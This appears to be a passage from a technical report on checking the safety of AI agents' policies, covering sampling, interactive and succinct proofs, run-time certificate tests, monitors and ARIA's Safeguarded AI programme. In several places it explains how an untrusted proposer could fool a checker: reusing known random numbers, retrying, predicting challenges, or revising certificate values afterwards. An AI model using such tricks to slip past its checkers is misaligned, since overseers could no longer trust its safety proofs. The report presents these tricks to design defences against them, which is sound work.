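Sampling also has trouble with claims about an unlimited future, because each simulation has to stop. The slow machine described earlier breaks with probability one in ten million each minute and one half overall. If the checker stops each run after 1,000 minutes, the machine will break in about one in 10,000 runs. Continuing each run until there is an outcome takes five million simulated minutes on average. In more complicated models, the checker may be unable to detect that an outcome is settled unless it stores the states it has visited, which gives up the memory advantage of sampling.

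If the model's probabilities are also unknown, the problem can be insoluble. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. The probability that this eventually happens is 1 if heads has any chance, and 0 otherwise. No finite number of tails can show which is the case.

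Sampling also needs a probability for every event, so it can't directly handle an environment whose moves are chosen rather than random. Suppose a person near the robot makes forty yes-or-no choices, and only one sequence leads to an accident. Random simulation would find that sequence about once in a trillion runs, but someone who wants to cause an accident can choose it every time. Kueffner and colleagues' method handles choices by estimating the probabilities for each action separately and then calculating bounds for the best choice. This works, but the amount of computation again depends on the number of states.

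### When the proposer can try again

A checker that accepts each unsafe proposal with probability 1 per cent will accept one in every 100 on average, and has a 63 per cent chance of accepting at least one of the first 100. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025) similarly describes 99 per cent confidence as at most one expected wrong verdict in 100 uses. A sound deterministic checker rejects every false certificate, so retrying does not raise the chance of acceptance.

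Under the zero-failure rule, the chance of wrongly accepting a policy is as high as 1 per cent only when the policy's risk is right at the permitted limit. A policy with twice the permitted risk passes with probability 0.01², or one in 10,000, and one with ten times the permitted risk passes with probability 10^−20. So a proposer that keeps trying can realistically get a slightly unsafe policy accepted, but not a very dangerous one.

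This reassurance depends on using fresh random numbers for every check. If the checker reuses the same 4.6 million sequences and the proposer learns them, the proposer can write a policy that behaves well in those runs and passes, however dangerous it is elsewhere. The checker should therefore draw its random numbers only after the proposer has submitted the final policy.

The checker can also reduce the permitted chance of error with each attempt, so that the total stays below a fixed limit. For example, if the limit is 1 per cent, attempt number *k* can have a chance of error of at most 0.01/(*k*(*k* + 1)). These amounts never add up to more than 0.01, because the sum 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … approaches 1. The table shows the effect for a permitted risk of one in a million.

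| Attempt | Permitted error | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 5.3 million |
| 100 | about 10^−6 | 13.8 million |
| 1,000,000 | about 10^−14 | 32.2 million |

Protection against a million retries therefore takes only about six times as many runs per check. This figure depends on how the permitted error is divided among the attempts. Halving it at each attempt also keeps the total below 1 per cent, but attempt 100 then needs 74 million runs and the millionth about 693 billion. The count has to include every attempt, so restarting or copying the agent must not reset the error budget.

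Retries can also occur within a single check, when the checker calculates a confidence interval, finds it too wide, and adds more runs until the interval is narrow enough. Each interval may have the right error rate on its own, but the checker has many chances to stop at a misleading one. Kueffner and colleagues found that most earlier methods for MDPs with unknown probabilities have this flaw, which invalidates their proofs of correctness. One earlier method avoided it by splitting the error budget between rounds. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that, with the stated confidence, are all correct at once, so the checker can stop at any point. Their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art.

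### Checking a count by asking questions

Interactive proofs also use randomness. The checker sends the proposer random questions, and a proposer making a false claim is very unlikely to answer all of them consistently. The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992, is an interactive proof for counting problems.

Take the two clauses "*a* or *b*" and "*b* or *c*". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both, which is why the robot in the earlier example fell with probability 5/8. To check the number 5 without going through all eight assignments, the checker first turns the formula into a polynomial:

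*P*(*a*, *b*, *c*) = (*a* + *b* − *ab*)(*b* + *c* − *bc*).

If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, *P* is 1 when both clauses are true and 0 otherwise, so the sum of *P* over all eight assignments is the count. The protocol also uses the polynomial's values at numbers other than 0 and 1. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 matters.

In round 1, the proposer leaves *a* as a variable, adds up *P* over the four combinations of *b* and *c*, and sends the result, *a* + 2. The checker adds the values of *a* + 2 at *a* = 0 and *a* = 1 and gets 2 + 3 = 5, which matches the claimed total. It then picks a random number for *a*, say 10, and calculates 10 + 2 = 12. The proposer now has to show that *P* adds up to 12 over the same four combinations when *a* is 10. The next two rounds do the same for *b* and *c*.

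| Round | Proposer sends | Sum of the values at 0 and 1 | Random number | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* + 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 | *a* = 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 + *b* − 9*b*² | 10 + 2 = 12 | *b* = 4 | 72 |
| 3 | 78*c* − 3 | −3 + 75 = 72 | *c* = 7 | 38 |

Finally, the checker calculates *P*(10, 4, 7) itself. This is (−26) × (−17) = 442, which leaves a remainder of 38, so the checker accepts.

Suppose the proposer claims that the count is 6. It can't send *a* + 2, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 5. It has to send something else, such as 2*a* + 2, which equals *a* + 2 only at *a* = 0. Unless the checker happens to pick 0, the proposer is left with another false claim. If the checker picks 10, for example, the proposer has to show that the remaining sum is 22, when it is really 12. The same thing happens in later rounds, and the checker finds the error through its own calculation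 at the end.

Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so a false claim becomes true in any one round with probability at most *d*/|F|, where |F| is the number of values the checker chooses from. Over *n* rounds, the total chance of accepting a false count is at most

*nd*/|F|.

In the example, *n* is 3, *d* is 2 and |F| is 101, so the limit on the chance of error is about 6 per cent. With the prime 2^61 − 1, it is about 2.6 × 10^−18. The limit applies to every false count, so a lucky proposer could pass off a count that is far from the true one. With sampling, large errors are much less likely than small ones.

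The order of the messages is essential. If the proposer knew in advance that the checker would pick *a* = 10, it could claim a count of 6 and send 86*a* + 61. Modulo 101, this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, and its value at 10 is 12, the true value. The proposer could then answer honestly for the rest of the protocol, and the checker would accept.

For a formula with 40 variables and a polynomial of degree at most 10 in each, the checker reads at most 440 numbers and evaluates the polynomial once. Without shortcuts, the proposer has to add about half a trillion terms for each point of the first polynomial it sends.

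### What IP = PSPACE offers an agent

Adi Shamir, building on the sumcheck protocol, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions for which a polynomial-length exchange with a prover can convince a randomized polynomial-time checker, with only a tiny chance of error. Such a checker can therefore verify any claim in PSPACE, including a reachability bound for a given plan with loops on a compact model. Yet these bounds are guaranteed to have short certificates only if NP = PSPACE. Bounds that must hold under every policy with no limit on steps are EXPTIME-complete, so the result covers them only if PSPACE = EXPTIME.

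The theorem doesn't usefully limit the proposer's work, which may be exponential. If the proposer needs a century to answer the first question, an agent can't wait for it, no matter how quickly the checker could verify the answer.

*Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) made the proposer's work manageable for one group of problems. Its tool, blic, counts solutions with decision diagrams, the graphs in which Holtzen and colleagues' tool stores sequences of events. The protocol starts from a claim about the whole formula and repeatedly replaces it with claims about smaller parts, until only single variables remain and the checker can calculate their values itself. After each logical operation, the protocol replaces powers such as *x*² with *x*, which makes no difference when *x* is 0 or 1 and keeps the degree at 2 or less.

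The polynomials that the proposer needs correspond to intermediate steps in building the diagrams. With some extra bookkeeping, the proposer can therefore answer the checker's questions in time proportional to the time it takes to solve the problem. In practice, answering took about 2.8 times as long as building the diagrams. The proposer is fast only when the diagrams are small, and Couillard and colleagues acknowledge that diagrams can be a poor choice for problems with many variables.

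The solver blic solved 96 of 172 test problems, while three other solvers each solved between 87 and 98. The problems were logical formulas with "for every" and "there is", and deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete in general. On the largest version of a domino game, blic was compared with PGBDDQ, a solver that writes conventional proofs.

| | blic | PGBDDQ |
|---|---|---|
| Solving and producing the evidence | 25 s | 4,864 s |
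| Data for the checker | 132 MiB | 7,465 MiB |
| Checking | 0.95 s | 5,141 s |

PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python, which accounts for some of the difference in speed. In all these tests, blic's checker had at most about a one in 800 million chance of accepting a false answer, and repeating the conversation squares that probability. The protocol's code is only about 400 lines long, roughly the size of HOL Light's kernel. Whether modern SAT solvers can answer such questions efficiently is still open.

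### Certified counts

Some counting problems can be checked without accepting any error. An exact model counter, a program that counts the assignments satisfying a formula, can output a circuit that makes the count easy to compute. For the two clauses above, the circuit could be "*b*, or else not-*b* and *a* and *c*". The two sides of the "or" can't both be true, so their counts can be added. The first side leaves *a* and *c* free, which gives four assignments, and the second gives one, so the total is five. The circuit also works when true and false aren't equally likely. If each variable is independently true with probability 0.1, both clauses hold with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.109.

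The certificate also has to prove that the circuit is equivalent to the original formula. In *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025) developed CPOG, a format for such certificates, and a checker that they proved correct in Lean. The counter d4 solved 123 of 180 competition formulas within 4,000 seconds, and Bryant and colleagues certified 111 of these counts with a faster, unverified checker.

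Fichte and Szeider (2026), in *count-catcher*, turn these certificates into Lean theorems. They succeeded for 96 of the same 180 formulas, and for eight more with a longer time limit. For the 96, the median times were 3.5 seconds for counting, 30.3 seconds for producing the certificate, and 15.7 seconds for the whole Lean run. Nearly all the failures happened before checking began, because d4 or the certificate generator ran out of time or memory.

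The largest example is the number of Latin squares of order 8, which are 8 × 8 grids where each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column. There are about 1.09 × 10^20 of them, and listing them at a million per second would take over three million years. The proof used 737 certificates, which Lean checked in about 90 hours. Checking was far faster than listing the squares, but the certificates totalled 7.9 TB, so exact evidence can be very large even in a clever format.

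Lean runs these checks as compiled code for speed instead of passing every step through its kernel, so its compiler and runtime are part of the trusted base. Fichte and Szeider found that the unverified CPOG checker reported a wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates. Correcting one line of code fixed the problem.

An approximate count may need much less evidence. One common method adds random parity conditions, such as "an odd number of these variables are true", each of which removes about half of the remaining solutions. If a formula has about a trillion solutions, thirty conditions leave about a thousand. A SAT solver can list these and prove there are no others. Multiplying their number by 2^30 gives an estimate of the total, and repeating the process with new conditions makes a large error unlikely. The proposer must not choose the conditions, because it could pick ones that exclude most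 of the bad outcomes.

Unlike ordinary sampling, this method works well for rare events because its error is a percentage of the count. If only a thousand of a trillion coin-flip sequences are bad, the solver can list them all without adding conditions. But it must still prove that there are no others, and that proof may be exponentially long. Tan and colleagues introduced certificates for approximate counts in 2024 with the tool ApproxMCCert. A theorem prover verifies the random method's stated error rate once, and the certificate for each count covers the solver's answers.

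### Succinct proofs of computation

In an interactive proof, the checker has to take part in the exchange. Nobody else can trust a record of it, because the two sides could have agreed on the questions beforehand. A common solution is to compute each question from a cryptographic hash of the earlier messages, so that the proposer can't predict it before committing to those messages. The proposer can then produce the whole proof alone.

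This brings back the retry problem, since the proposer can now make false proofs in private and submit only one that passes. An error rate of one in 800 million would be too high, because a fast computer could make that many attempts. Such systems therefore need error rates so small that no feasible number of attempts would succeed.

Succinct proofs apply these ideas to whole programs. The proposer runs a program and produces a short proof that it gave the stated output, and the checker verifies the proof without running the program again. In principle, a powerful computer could run a long safety check, using any of the deterministic checkers described so far, and give a small checker a short proof that the policy passed.

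Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, tried this by running nanoda, an independent checker for Lean, inside SP1, a system that produces succinct proofs for ordinary programs. SP1 can produce a proof of several megabytes, or take more time to compress it to 4 KB. In their setup, the compressed proof also hides the original Lean proof. The table gives the time to produce and check each kind.

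| Theorem | Lean alone | Larger proof: produce, check | Compressed proof: produce, check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not-not-not-*A* implies not-*A* | 1.2 ms | 11.9 s, 58 ms | 909 s, 292 ms |
| *n* + 0 = 0 + *n* | 2.3 ms | 105 s, 151 ms | 1,144 s, 274 ms |
| *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* | 2.6 ms | 120 s, 135 ms | 957 s, 276 ms |

For these theorems, checking the succinct proof takes longer than running Lean. It should be faster than Lean for theorems that take Lean longer to check, because the time to verify the succinct proof hardly depends on the theorem. But producing even the larger proof took 10,000 to 46,000 times as long as Lean's check. If the higher ratio held for longer computations, proving that a one-minute check had passed would take about a month. These theorems are too small for a reliable prediction, and Wang and colleagues expect graphics cards or a network of computers to make the process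 faster.

Succinct proofs also depend on unproved cryptographic assumptions. This example assumes that nobody can find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash and that the underlying proof system is secure. The person checking needs a correct copy of SP1's verifier and a trustworthy identifier for the program that was supposed to run. The program must also be correct, because the proof shows only what the program output. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) reports a valid succinct proof of a false claim, which the company produced by exploiting bugs in a program that Google wrote to check quantum circuits. Google has since fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims are unaffected.

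Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output of an AI system, and suggests using succinct proofs. His reason is that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant output above a certain complexity. But his theorem is about statements that an output is both compliant and highly complex. Such a statement can be unprovable because of the complexity claim, even if a simple calculation shows that the output is compliant. A better reason to use succinct proofs is that they shift work from the checker to the proposer.

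A succinct proof could show that the proposer had simulated a policy 4.6 million times without an accident, but the checker would have to supply the random numbers. If the proposer calculated them from a hash of the policy, it could make trivial changes to a slightly unsafe policy, rerun the simulations each time, and submit the first version that happened to pass.

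## Checking each action at run time or a whole policy in advance

Many of the checks described so far take longer than a second, and a few would take longer than a human lifetime. How much this matters depends on whether the agent has to wait for a check before every action or only once, before it starts work.

### What fits into one second

If an agent acts once a second and every action needs a new proof, the proposer has to find the proof and the checker has to check it within that second. Finding the proof usually takes longer than checking it. At the speeds given earlier, Lean's official checker can read about 55,000 lines of exported proof in a second, and the verified checker for explicit models can read a certificate for about 33,000 states. But a typical grid check of a neural certificate takes 20 seconds, and 4.6 million one-second simulations take 77 minutes on a thousand processors.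 So a new proof for every action is realistic only for small models or simple claims.

If one proof covers the whole policy, a check that takes an hour adds little overhead for an agent that then works for a year. While the agent runs, the checker only has to confirm that the agent is still using the approved policy. But any change to the policy, such as a new task or an update from learning, requires a new proof. A general-purpose agent that works out what to do as instructions arrive may have no fixed policy simple enough to verify.

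A third arrangement is to store a certificate and test one inequality before each action.

| Arrangement | Work before the agent starts | Work before each action | If the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New proof for every action | None | Find a proof and check it | No extra work |
| One proof for the whole policy | Seconds to hours in the experiments described earlier | None | A new proof |
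| Stored certificate with a local test | Confirm that some action will always pass | Calculate one expected value | No extra work, but the new actions must pass |

### The local test

For explicit models, the stored certificate gives a number *x*(*s*) between 0 and 1 for each state, with *x* = 1 in every bad state. When the agent is in state *s* and proposes an action, the checker allows it only if the expected value of *x* in the next state is at most *x*(*s*). The checker tests this only for the current state and the proposed action. If the agent starts in *s*₀ and takes only actions that pass, the probability that it ever reaches a bad state is at most *x*(*s*₀).

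The proof is similar to the proof of Ville's inequality. Suppose *x* stays at 1 once the agent has reached a bad state. The expected value of *x* can't rise above *x*(*s*₀), because the checker rejects every action that would raise it. It also can't be lower than the probability that the agent has already reached a bad state.

The argument uses the inequality only in states that the agent visits. A model with 40 yes-or-no variables has about a trillion states, but an agent that acts once a second visits at most 31.5 million of them in a year. The values of *x* for the other states can be wrong without affecting the bound, so an untrusted neural network can supply *x*. The checker can replace any negative output with 0 and, if it can recognize bad states, set their values to 1.

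The vacuum cleaner's certificate gives 1/101 for the room and 3/101 for the edge. At the edge, the checker allows backing off because its expected value is exactly 3/101, but refuses sweeping along the edge because its expected value is 11/101. At the start of the report, nobody could judge "clean" without knowing what the robot would do at the edge. The checker can now allow "clean" because the certificate's number for the edge limits what the robot may do there.

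The test takes one look-up and one multiplication for each possible next state. With ten next states in memory, this should take a few microseconds at most. If *x* comes from a neural network with 4,000 parameters and the checker divides the noise into 144 combinations, the test needs about 600,000 multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in about a millisecond. A grid check repeats this calculation for every cell, which is why the six-dimensional example would take 1,500 years. The local test does it for one state at a time. Extra dimensions of noise still add a lot of computation, since six noise components with twelve intervals each make about 3 million combinations.

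### A million small risks

A simpler rule would be to allow any action whose probability of causing an accident is at most one in a million. If the risks are independent and all at the limit, an agent that takes a million actions has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one accident. At one action a second, a million actions take less than twelve days. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent for a year at that rate, the limit for each action would have to be about 3 in 10 billion.

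Such a rule also blocks actions only when it is too late to avoid the danger. Cleaning the room has no immediate risk of a fall, so the rule would always allow it. Once the robot reaches the edge, both of its actions are far too risky, and the rule forbids them.

The local test limits the total risk over the whole run, but it can't remove unavoidable risk. If every action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an accident and the agent never stops, an accident is certain eventually, and no certificate can start below 1. The designer then has to limit the claim to a fixed period and let *x* depend on the time left. For example, *x* could be the number of remaining actions divided by a million, which starts at about 8.6 per cent for a day of 86,400 actions. Each new day needs its own risk allowance, which is added to the previous ones.

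### When no action passes

The bound assumes that the agent never takes an action that fails the test. But the agent can't always wait for a better proposal, because standing still is also an action and can be dangerous, for example on a motorway.

Suppose an untrusted proposer gives 0.005 for the room and 0.01 for the edge. Cleaning passes, because its expected value is 0.7 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0045, which is below 0.005. At the edge, backing off gives 0.98 × 0.005 + 0.02 = 0.0249, which is above 0.01, and sweeping gives an even higher value, so the robot has no permitted action there. If it always backs off anyway, its true probability of falling, starting from the room, is 1/101, almost twice the certificate's value of 0.005.

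The global check confirms in advance that at least one action passes in every state the agent could reach. It takes more computation than checking a single action at run time, because it has to cover all those states.

A designer can reduce the work by checking only a simple fallback policy in advance. Let *b*(*s*) be a certified upper bound on the probability of harm if the fallback takes over in state *s*. If the checker uses *b* as *x*, the fallback's action passes in every state, because a policy's certificate satisfies the inequality for that policy's actions. The main agent then needs no certificate of its own. It can take any action that passes, and the fallback takes over when the main agent finds none.

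This rule may be too strict. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's fallback is to go home if it is in the room, and to back off and then go home if it is at the edge. The risk *b* is 0 in the room and 0.02 at the edge. Cleaning leads to an expected *b* of 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, which is more than 0, so the robot is never allowed to clean.

We can solve this by giving the robot a risk budget, say 0.01. Each action uses up the amount by which it raises the expected value of *b*, and the checker rejects any action that would use more than remains. A minute of cleaning uses 0.002, so the robot can clean for five minutes. Backing off uses nothing, because the value of *b* at the edge already includes the risk of backing off. Sweeping along the edge would use 0.08, so the checker rejects it. The probability of falling is at most the starting value of *b* plus the budget of 0.01.

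The certificate with 1/101 for the room is more permissive at almost the same total risk. It is calculated using the chance that the robot will dock soon, so the robot can clean until it docks, after about five minutes of cleaning on average. A better certificate lets the agent do more useful work under the same limit.

### What the checker needs to know

The local test is fast only if the checker can calculate the expected value quickly. In a compact model, one action can have exponentially many outcomes, and the earlier PP-completeness result applies even to a plan with a single action. A suitable formula for *x* can avoid this difficulty. If *x* is a sum of separate terms for the stove and the arm, for example, the checker can calculate the expected value of each term and add them.

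Sampling is a poor substitute for calculating the expected value. If the checker may underestimate that value by ε at each step, the bound can rise by ε*N* over *N* steps. To add no more than 0.001 in a year, ε has to be about 3 × 10^−11, and Hoeffding's formula then requires over 10^21 samples for every action. Floating-point rounding is much less of a problem, because an error of 10^−16 per step adds only a few billionths in a year, and rounding up removes that.

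The checker also needs the agent's current state. If a poor camera leaves several possible states, the checker can require the action to pass in all of them.

Finally, the proposer has to commit to its numbers before the outcome is known. If it could change them afterwards, it could raise the number for the edge from 0.01 to 1 when the robot arrived there, and every action would then pass. It doesn't have to send the whole certificate in advance, though, because it can send the numbers for the possible next states with each action.

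### Simplex and ACAS X

Engineers used similar designs long before anyone proposed them for advanced AI. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s, partly so that operators could upgrade control software while a machine was running. A complicated, untrusted controller normally runs the machine. A decision module switches to a simple, trusted controller before the machine leaves the region where the simple one can still recover. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose backup controller is based on the control laws of the older 747.

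The decision can require very little computation. For a machine with four state variables and linear dynamics, the recoverable region can be an ellipsoid, and predicting the next state and testing whether it lies inside takes about forty multiplications. Basic Simplex involves no probabilities and corresponds to a certificate in which *x* is 0 inside the region and 1 outside it.

The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X does most of its computation in advance. Its designers modelled encounters between aircraft as an MDP and computed the expected cost of each advisory in each state. In flight, the system estimates the current state about once a second and looks up the costs in a table. For the unmanned-aircraft version, the table took up more than 2 GB, so researchers trained the 45 ACAS Xu networks described earlier to replace it.

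The table makes ACAS X fast, but it isn't a safety certificate, because its values weigh the danger of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary advisories. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to prove when advisories are safe, given assumptions about how the aircraft move. They found cases where the version of ACAS X at that time gave advice that conflicted with their theorem. A look-up during a flight would not have revealed these conflicts, because it only returns what the table contains.

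### Monitoring the certificate

The local test calculates expected values from the world model, so if the model understates the chance of slipping at the edge, every action may pass even though the real risk is much higher than the model implies. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that watches the deployed system and raises an alarm when its behaviour is inconsistent with the certificate.

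Even a valid certificate's value can rise by chance, so one observation is not enough. The monitor therefore starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets at each step that the certificate's value will rise more than it should. While the certificate's condition holds, no betting strategy can increase the monitor's expected wealth. If the alarm sounds when wealth reaches 1/δ, the probability of a false alarm is at most δ however long the monitor runs, by Ville's inequality.

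In an example by Giacobbe and colleagues, a robot is 10 units from its target. At each step it moves 0.01 forwards or slips 0.01 backwards. The model gives a slip probability of 1/4, so the distance should fall by 0.005 per step on average. In reality, part of the route may be a hill where the robot slips more often. If the monitor always makes the largest bet allowed, a forward step multiplies its wealth by 3/4 and a slip multiplies it by 7/4. At the modelled slip rate, the average factor is 1.

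Suppose the real slip probability is 1/2. A slip and a forward step together multiply the wealth by about 1.31, so the monitor typically takes about 34 steps to reach 100, the threshold for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. If the slip probability is 0.27, even the best fixed bet typically takes about 4,400 steps, which is over an hour at one step a second. So a monitor can detect a large error in the model quickly but may take a long time to detect a small one.

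In practice, the best bet isn't known in advance, so Giacobbe and colleagues divide the wealth among several strategies. They found that strategies giving more weight to recent observations and nearby states were better at detecting local violations. Each step takes little computation, because the monitor only has to evaluate the certificate and update the bets.

The monitor's guarantee limits the probability of false alarms, which helps avoid needless shutdowns. A safety engineer would also want a limit on the probability that the monitor misses a real violation, but no general limit is possible without further assumptions, because the system might behave correctly until the step that causes the accident. Giacobbe and colleagues instead used experiments to measure how well the monitor detected violations.

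*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025), by Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, deals with certificates that may be too large to verify everywhere in advance. Their monitor verifies the certificate while the system runs, in a region around the current state that covers where the system could soon go. Checking a region takes more computation than testing one point, but it can reveal a fault before the system reaches it.

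### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The difficulty of checking is also part of a dispute about guaranteed safe AI, a family of designs that Dalrymple and colleagues define as having a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) are among the most optimistic. In *Provably Safe Systems*, they propose that even an AI system nobody understands should have to prove that its recommended actions are safe, and they say that machines can check such proofs in advance or in real time. As evidence that checking is easy, they cite a 300-line Python verifier for Metamath that runs in linear time and can check any proof in ZFC.

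This describes the verifier accurately, but its running time is linear in the length of the proof. The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples would take weeks to read at any realistic speed. The example also has little bearing on probability bounds. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list it as an open challenge to prove that a probabilistic program's undesirable outcomes have probabilities below given limits.

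They also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, because computers have finitely many states. This argument concerns whether a proof exists, not whether it is short enough to use. Every proof that a system is safe may be too long to write down, so the lack of a usable proof doesn't show that an attacker can succeed.

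Dalrymple and colleagues set a weaker requirement, and their definition accepts a proof certificate, a probabilistic bound, an asymptotic guarantee or a comparable assurance. An asymptotic guarantee means that an estimate of the risk converges to a valid bound as the computer does more work. Such a guarantee can make checking practical, but it may be of little use when an agent has to act. Value iteration also converges to the right answer, yet on the slow machine described earlier it could stop at an estimate of one in ten million when the true probability was one half. A verifier that has to return a result within a second needs a bound that is valid when it stops.

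Critics doubt that strong guarantees about the physical world are attainable, and expect proofs to cover only rough approximations of it for short periods. Most of this objection is about the world model, and a faster checker wouldn't resolve it. Defenders reply that an imprecise model can still be sound if it overestimates the risk. They add that short guarantees are useful if the agent stops or switches to a safe mode unless it passes a new check.

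Short periods also make checking more manageable. David Dalrymple (davidad) describes a design in which a top-level agent runs for a few days before human operators decide whether to redeploy it. It delegates most tasks to narrower agents that have much tighter time limits and are redeployed automatically. A check that takes several hours could be acceptable for the top-level agent but useless for one that runs for a minute.

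Davidad expects existing model-checking methods to scale poorly. He thinks AI heuristics will have to help search for certificates, and that the hard problem is finding a good way to build world models out of parts. He also says that sound probability bounds can be computed in finite time, even for models with continuous states, but that tighter bounds take more computing time and a policy is not deployed if its bound is too loose.

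The methods described in earlier sections support both parts of this view. Interval iteration gives a valid bound whenever it stops, and coarse cells can replace a continuous space if the checker uses the worst case within each cell. One way to do this is with an interval MDP, which gives each probability a range instead of an exact value. If backing off from the edge fails with probability between 0.01 and 0.03, for example, the certificate has to use 0.03, and the bound for the room rises from about 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. But unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, some true bounds on compact models have no short certificate for AI heuristics to find, so the plan depends on building models whose structure permits short ones.

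In an online discussion of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, one participant said that proof checking on such a world model would probably be unworkable. Another replied that it would be hard but not necessarily unworkable, partly because the model only has to predict variables that matter for safety. The reply is plausible when there are few such variables. A robot's checker may be able to ignore 29 of a building's 30 doors, but leaving out a variable that changes the risk would make the bound either looser or false.

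### Where ARIA's programme stands

The Safeguarded AI programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with £59 million in funding, is the largest test of these ideas described here. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis by Ammann, says that a small, trusted checker can check neural certificates with far less computation than it takes to find them. This is often true, but checking can still take a lot of computation. The work in a grid check grows exponentially with dimension, and the exact checker for Marabou's proofs took over a hundred times as long as the search that produced them. The claim holds better for the local test than for a check of the whole state space.

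Ammann also acknowledges critics' point that someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it applies to the system in front of them. For software, they can check this by comparing a cryptographic hash, which takes little computation. Confirming that a physical machine matches its description may require an inspection, which can take far more effort than running the checker.

The programme has changed direction twice in a short time. In late 2025 it cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research. ARIA (2025) said that it would probably have selected no team, and that it expected many of the required capabilities to emerge without dedicated funding. Ammann writes that £18 million moved from this work to tools for modelling and verification. She also thinks countries are less likely than before to agree in time on "gatekeepers", the checkers that would stand between powerful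 AI systems and the world.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has also dropped a planned second call for projects on physical systems, although projects from the first call will run to completion. It is instead funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Ammann has replaced davidad as programme director, and davidad is now a technical adviser. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

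ARIA attributes the change to rapid progress in AI and the urgency of cyber defence, not to the cost of checking. The change still moves the demonstrations towards claims that suit theorem provers, for example that a program never gives access without valid credentials. These claims usually involve no probabilities or physical world model, so successful projects would provide little evidence about checking reachability bounds for robots.

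Research on such bounds continues in the theoretical part of the programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists Giacobbe's work on supermartingale certificates and Abate's on certifying AI agents as active. Ammann still hopes to reach physical systems as the tools improve, including ones whose main controller, run-time monitor and backup controller are certified together.
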